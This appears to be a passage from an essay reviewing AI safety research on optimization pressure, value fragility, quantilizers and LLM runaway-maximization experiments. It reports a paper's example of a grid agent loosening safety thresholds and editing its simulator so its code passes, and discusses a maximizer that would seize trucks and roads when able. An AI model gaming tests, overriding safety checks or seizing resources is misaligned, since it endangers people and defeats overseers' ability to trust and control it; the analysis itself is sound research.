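| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.962 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.735 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | −8.95 |

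Moderate pressure works better than either extreme, but we could identify the best row only because we knew the harm that the painter ignores. The law guarantees that a good value of *λ* exists for some proxy. It gives no method for finding that value or for checking that a developer's proxy has such a value.

In the paper's main practical example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises its score but also the risk of a huge blackout. The paper also discusses letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, but its theorems don't cover this case.

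### One wrong value in a railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines how good a test of an agent's values would have to be to exclude every disastrous value function. Let *f* be the value people assign to each state of the world and *g* the agent's. The paper defines *g* as catastrophic if unlimited optimization of *g* drives the expected value of *f* to its minimum, whatever distribution the agent starts from and whatever optimization method it uses.

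Suppose a world has finitely many states and the test guarantees that *f* and *g* differ in at most a fraction *β* of them. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic *g* can pass exactly when *β* is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means that the test allows at least one wrong value. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a train junction. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9 to people, turning one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and turning both causes a crash, worth 0. An agent that agrees about the first three states but assigns 1.0 to the crash will cause it. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and the test must catch a wrong value in any of them.

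If people regard some states as perfect and *f* takes at least three values, the test can allow more mistakes, because a catastrophic *g* must also be wrong about every perfect state. In a continuous world, no such test is strict enough, because for any error rate and any tolerance above zero, some catastrophic *g* agrees with *f* almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state.

An agent can also bring about bad outcomes when it values everything people care about. Suppose the agent's value function *g*, like the human value function *f*, always increases with every attribute people care about, but weighs them differently. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Even if people want a balance, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many terrible meals as possible. The paper proves that maximizing a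 value function of this kind can lower human value to *η* exactly when some state is worth *η* or less to people and can't improve in one attribute without getting worse in another.

These theorems show that bad value functions can pass, but the paper says they don't show how likely training is to produce one. A value function with a thin spike at the worst state in the world would be an odd one to learn. Estimating the probability would require a realistic distribution over the value functions that training produces. Assuming that training prefers simple functions isn't enough, because simplicity depends on the choice of programming language.

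The bound on harm shows why the paper recommends considering quantilizers. We count a state as harmful, with *h* = 1, if *f* and *g* differ there by more than the tolerance. Passing the test means that the expected harm is below *β* under the distribution the testers sampled from. A quantilizer with that distribution as its base therefore ends up in a harmful state with probability below *β*/*q*. With *β* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, that is less than 1%. A maximizer goes straight to the spike, but a quantilizer is unlikely to hit it for the same reason the testers are unlikely to find it, which is that the spike is thin.

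This argument holds only with enough states and a realistic test. At the junction, with four equally likely states and *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer is equally likely to choose the crash or the safe straight route. If the agent's base distribution includes situations that the testers never sampled, *β* provides no information about them.

### Do language models stop at a target?

We can only learn whether today's systems overshoot by testing them. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested whether the familiar worry that reinforcement learners will maximize without bound still applies to language models. They built simple simulations based on biology and economics, with observations in a simplified format. Some involved *homeostasis*, where each quantity has a target and too much is as undesirable as too little, as with body temperature.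 In others, the model had to balance several quantities that it could increase without limit.

These experiments test mildness more directly than most, because overshooting the target is itself a failure. *BioBlue* (2025) reports that over long interactions, particularly with more than one objective, language models drifted toward increasing a single measure without limit. A short test would have missed this drift, since the models seem on the surface to have bounded aims and to handle several at once.

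The results don't establish why this happens. A model might have learned that higher numbers are better, and fall back on that when its instructions are far back in the text. Or it might repeat whatever it did last, so that one increase leads to another without any aim. If the second explanation is right, a model should get stuck just as readily reducing a quantity or doing nothing, and experimenters could check for that. An outcome-based criterion counts the behavior as a failure either way, which is reasonable if we only want to know whether to leave the system unattended. The cause matters more if we want to predict what a more capable model would do, because a habit of repetition probably wouldn't lead to a plan for seizing the roads. Simulations this simple give a model little chance to try such a plan.

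### The maximizer without trucks

Suppose the maximizer of success has no robot parts and no trucks. It then applies two coats and checks the result, just as the cost-counting painter does. Both have a divergence of 2.4 bits, and neither does harm. Any measure that uses only their outcomes gives them the same score.

We could try comparing the bits an agent uses with the bits available to it. With only the first three plans left, the plan of two coats and a check has the highest optimization power, about 2.4 bits, so the maximizer uses all the bits available. But the cost-counting painter chooses the same plan, so it does too. The comparison distinguishes them only when the equipment arrives and the maximizer rises to 13.3 bits. The cost-counting painter stays at 2.4, unless the new trucks also make the seizure low in cost.

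A locked garage has the same effect as missing trucks. If guards stop every attempt to leave, a painter's harmless record partly reflects the guards' work. A longer record doesn't help, because the thousandth job behind a locked door gives no more information than the first about what the painter would do outside.
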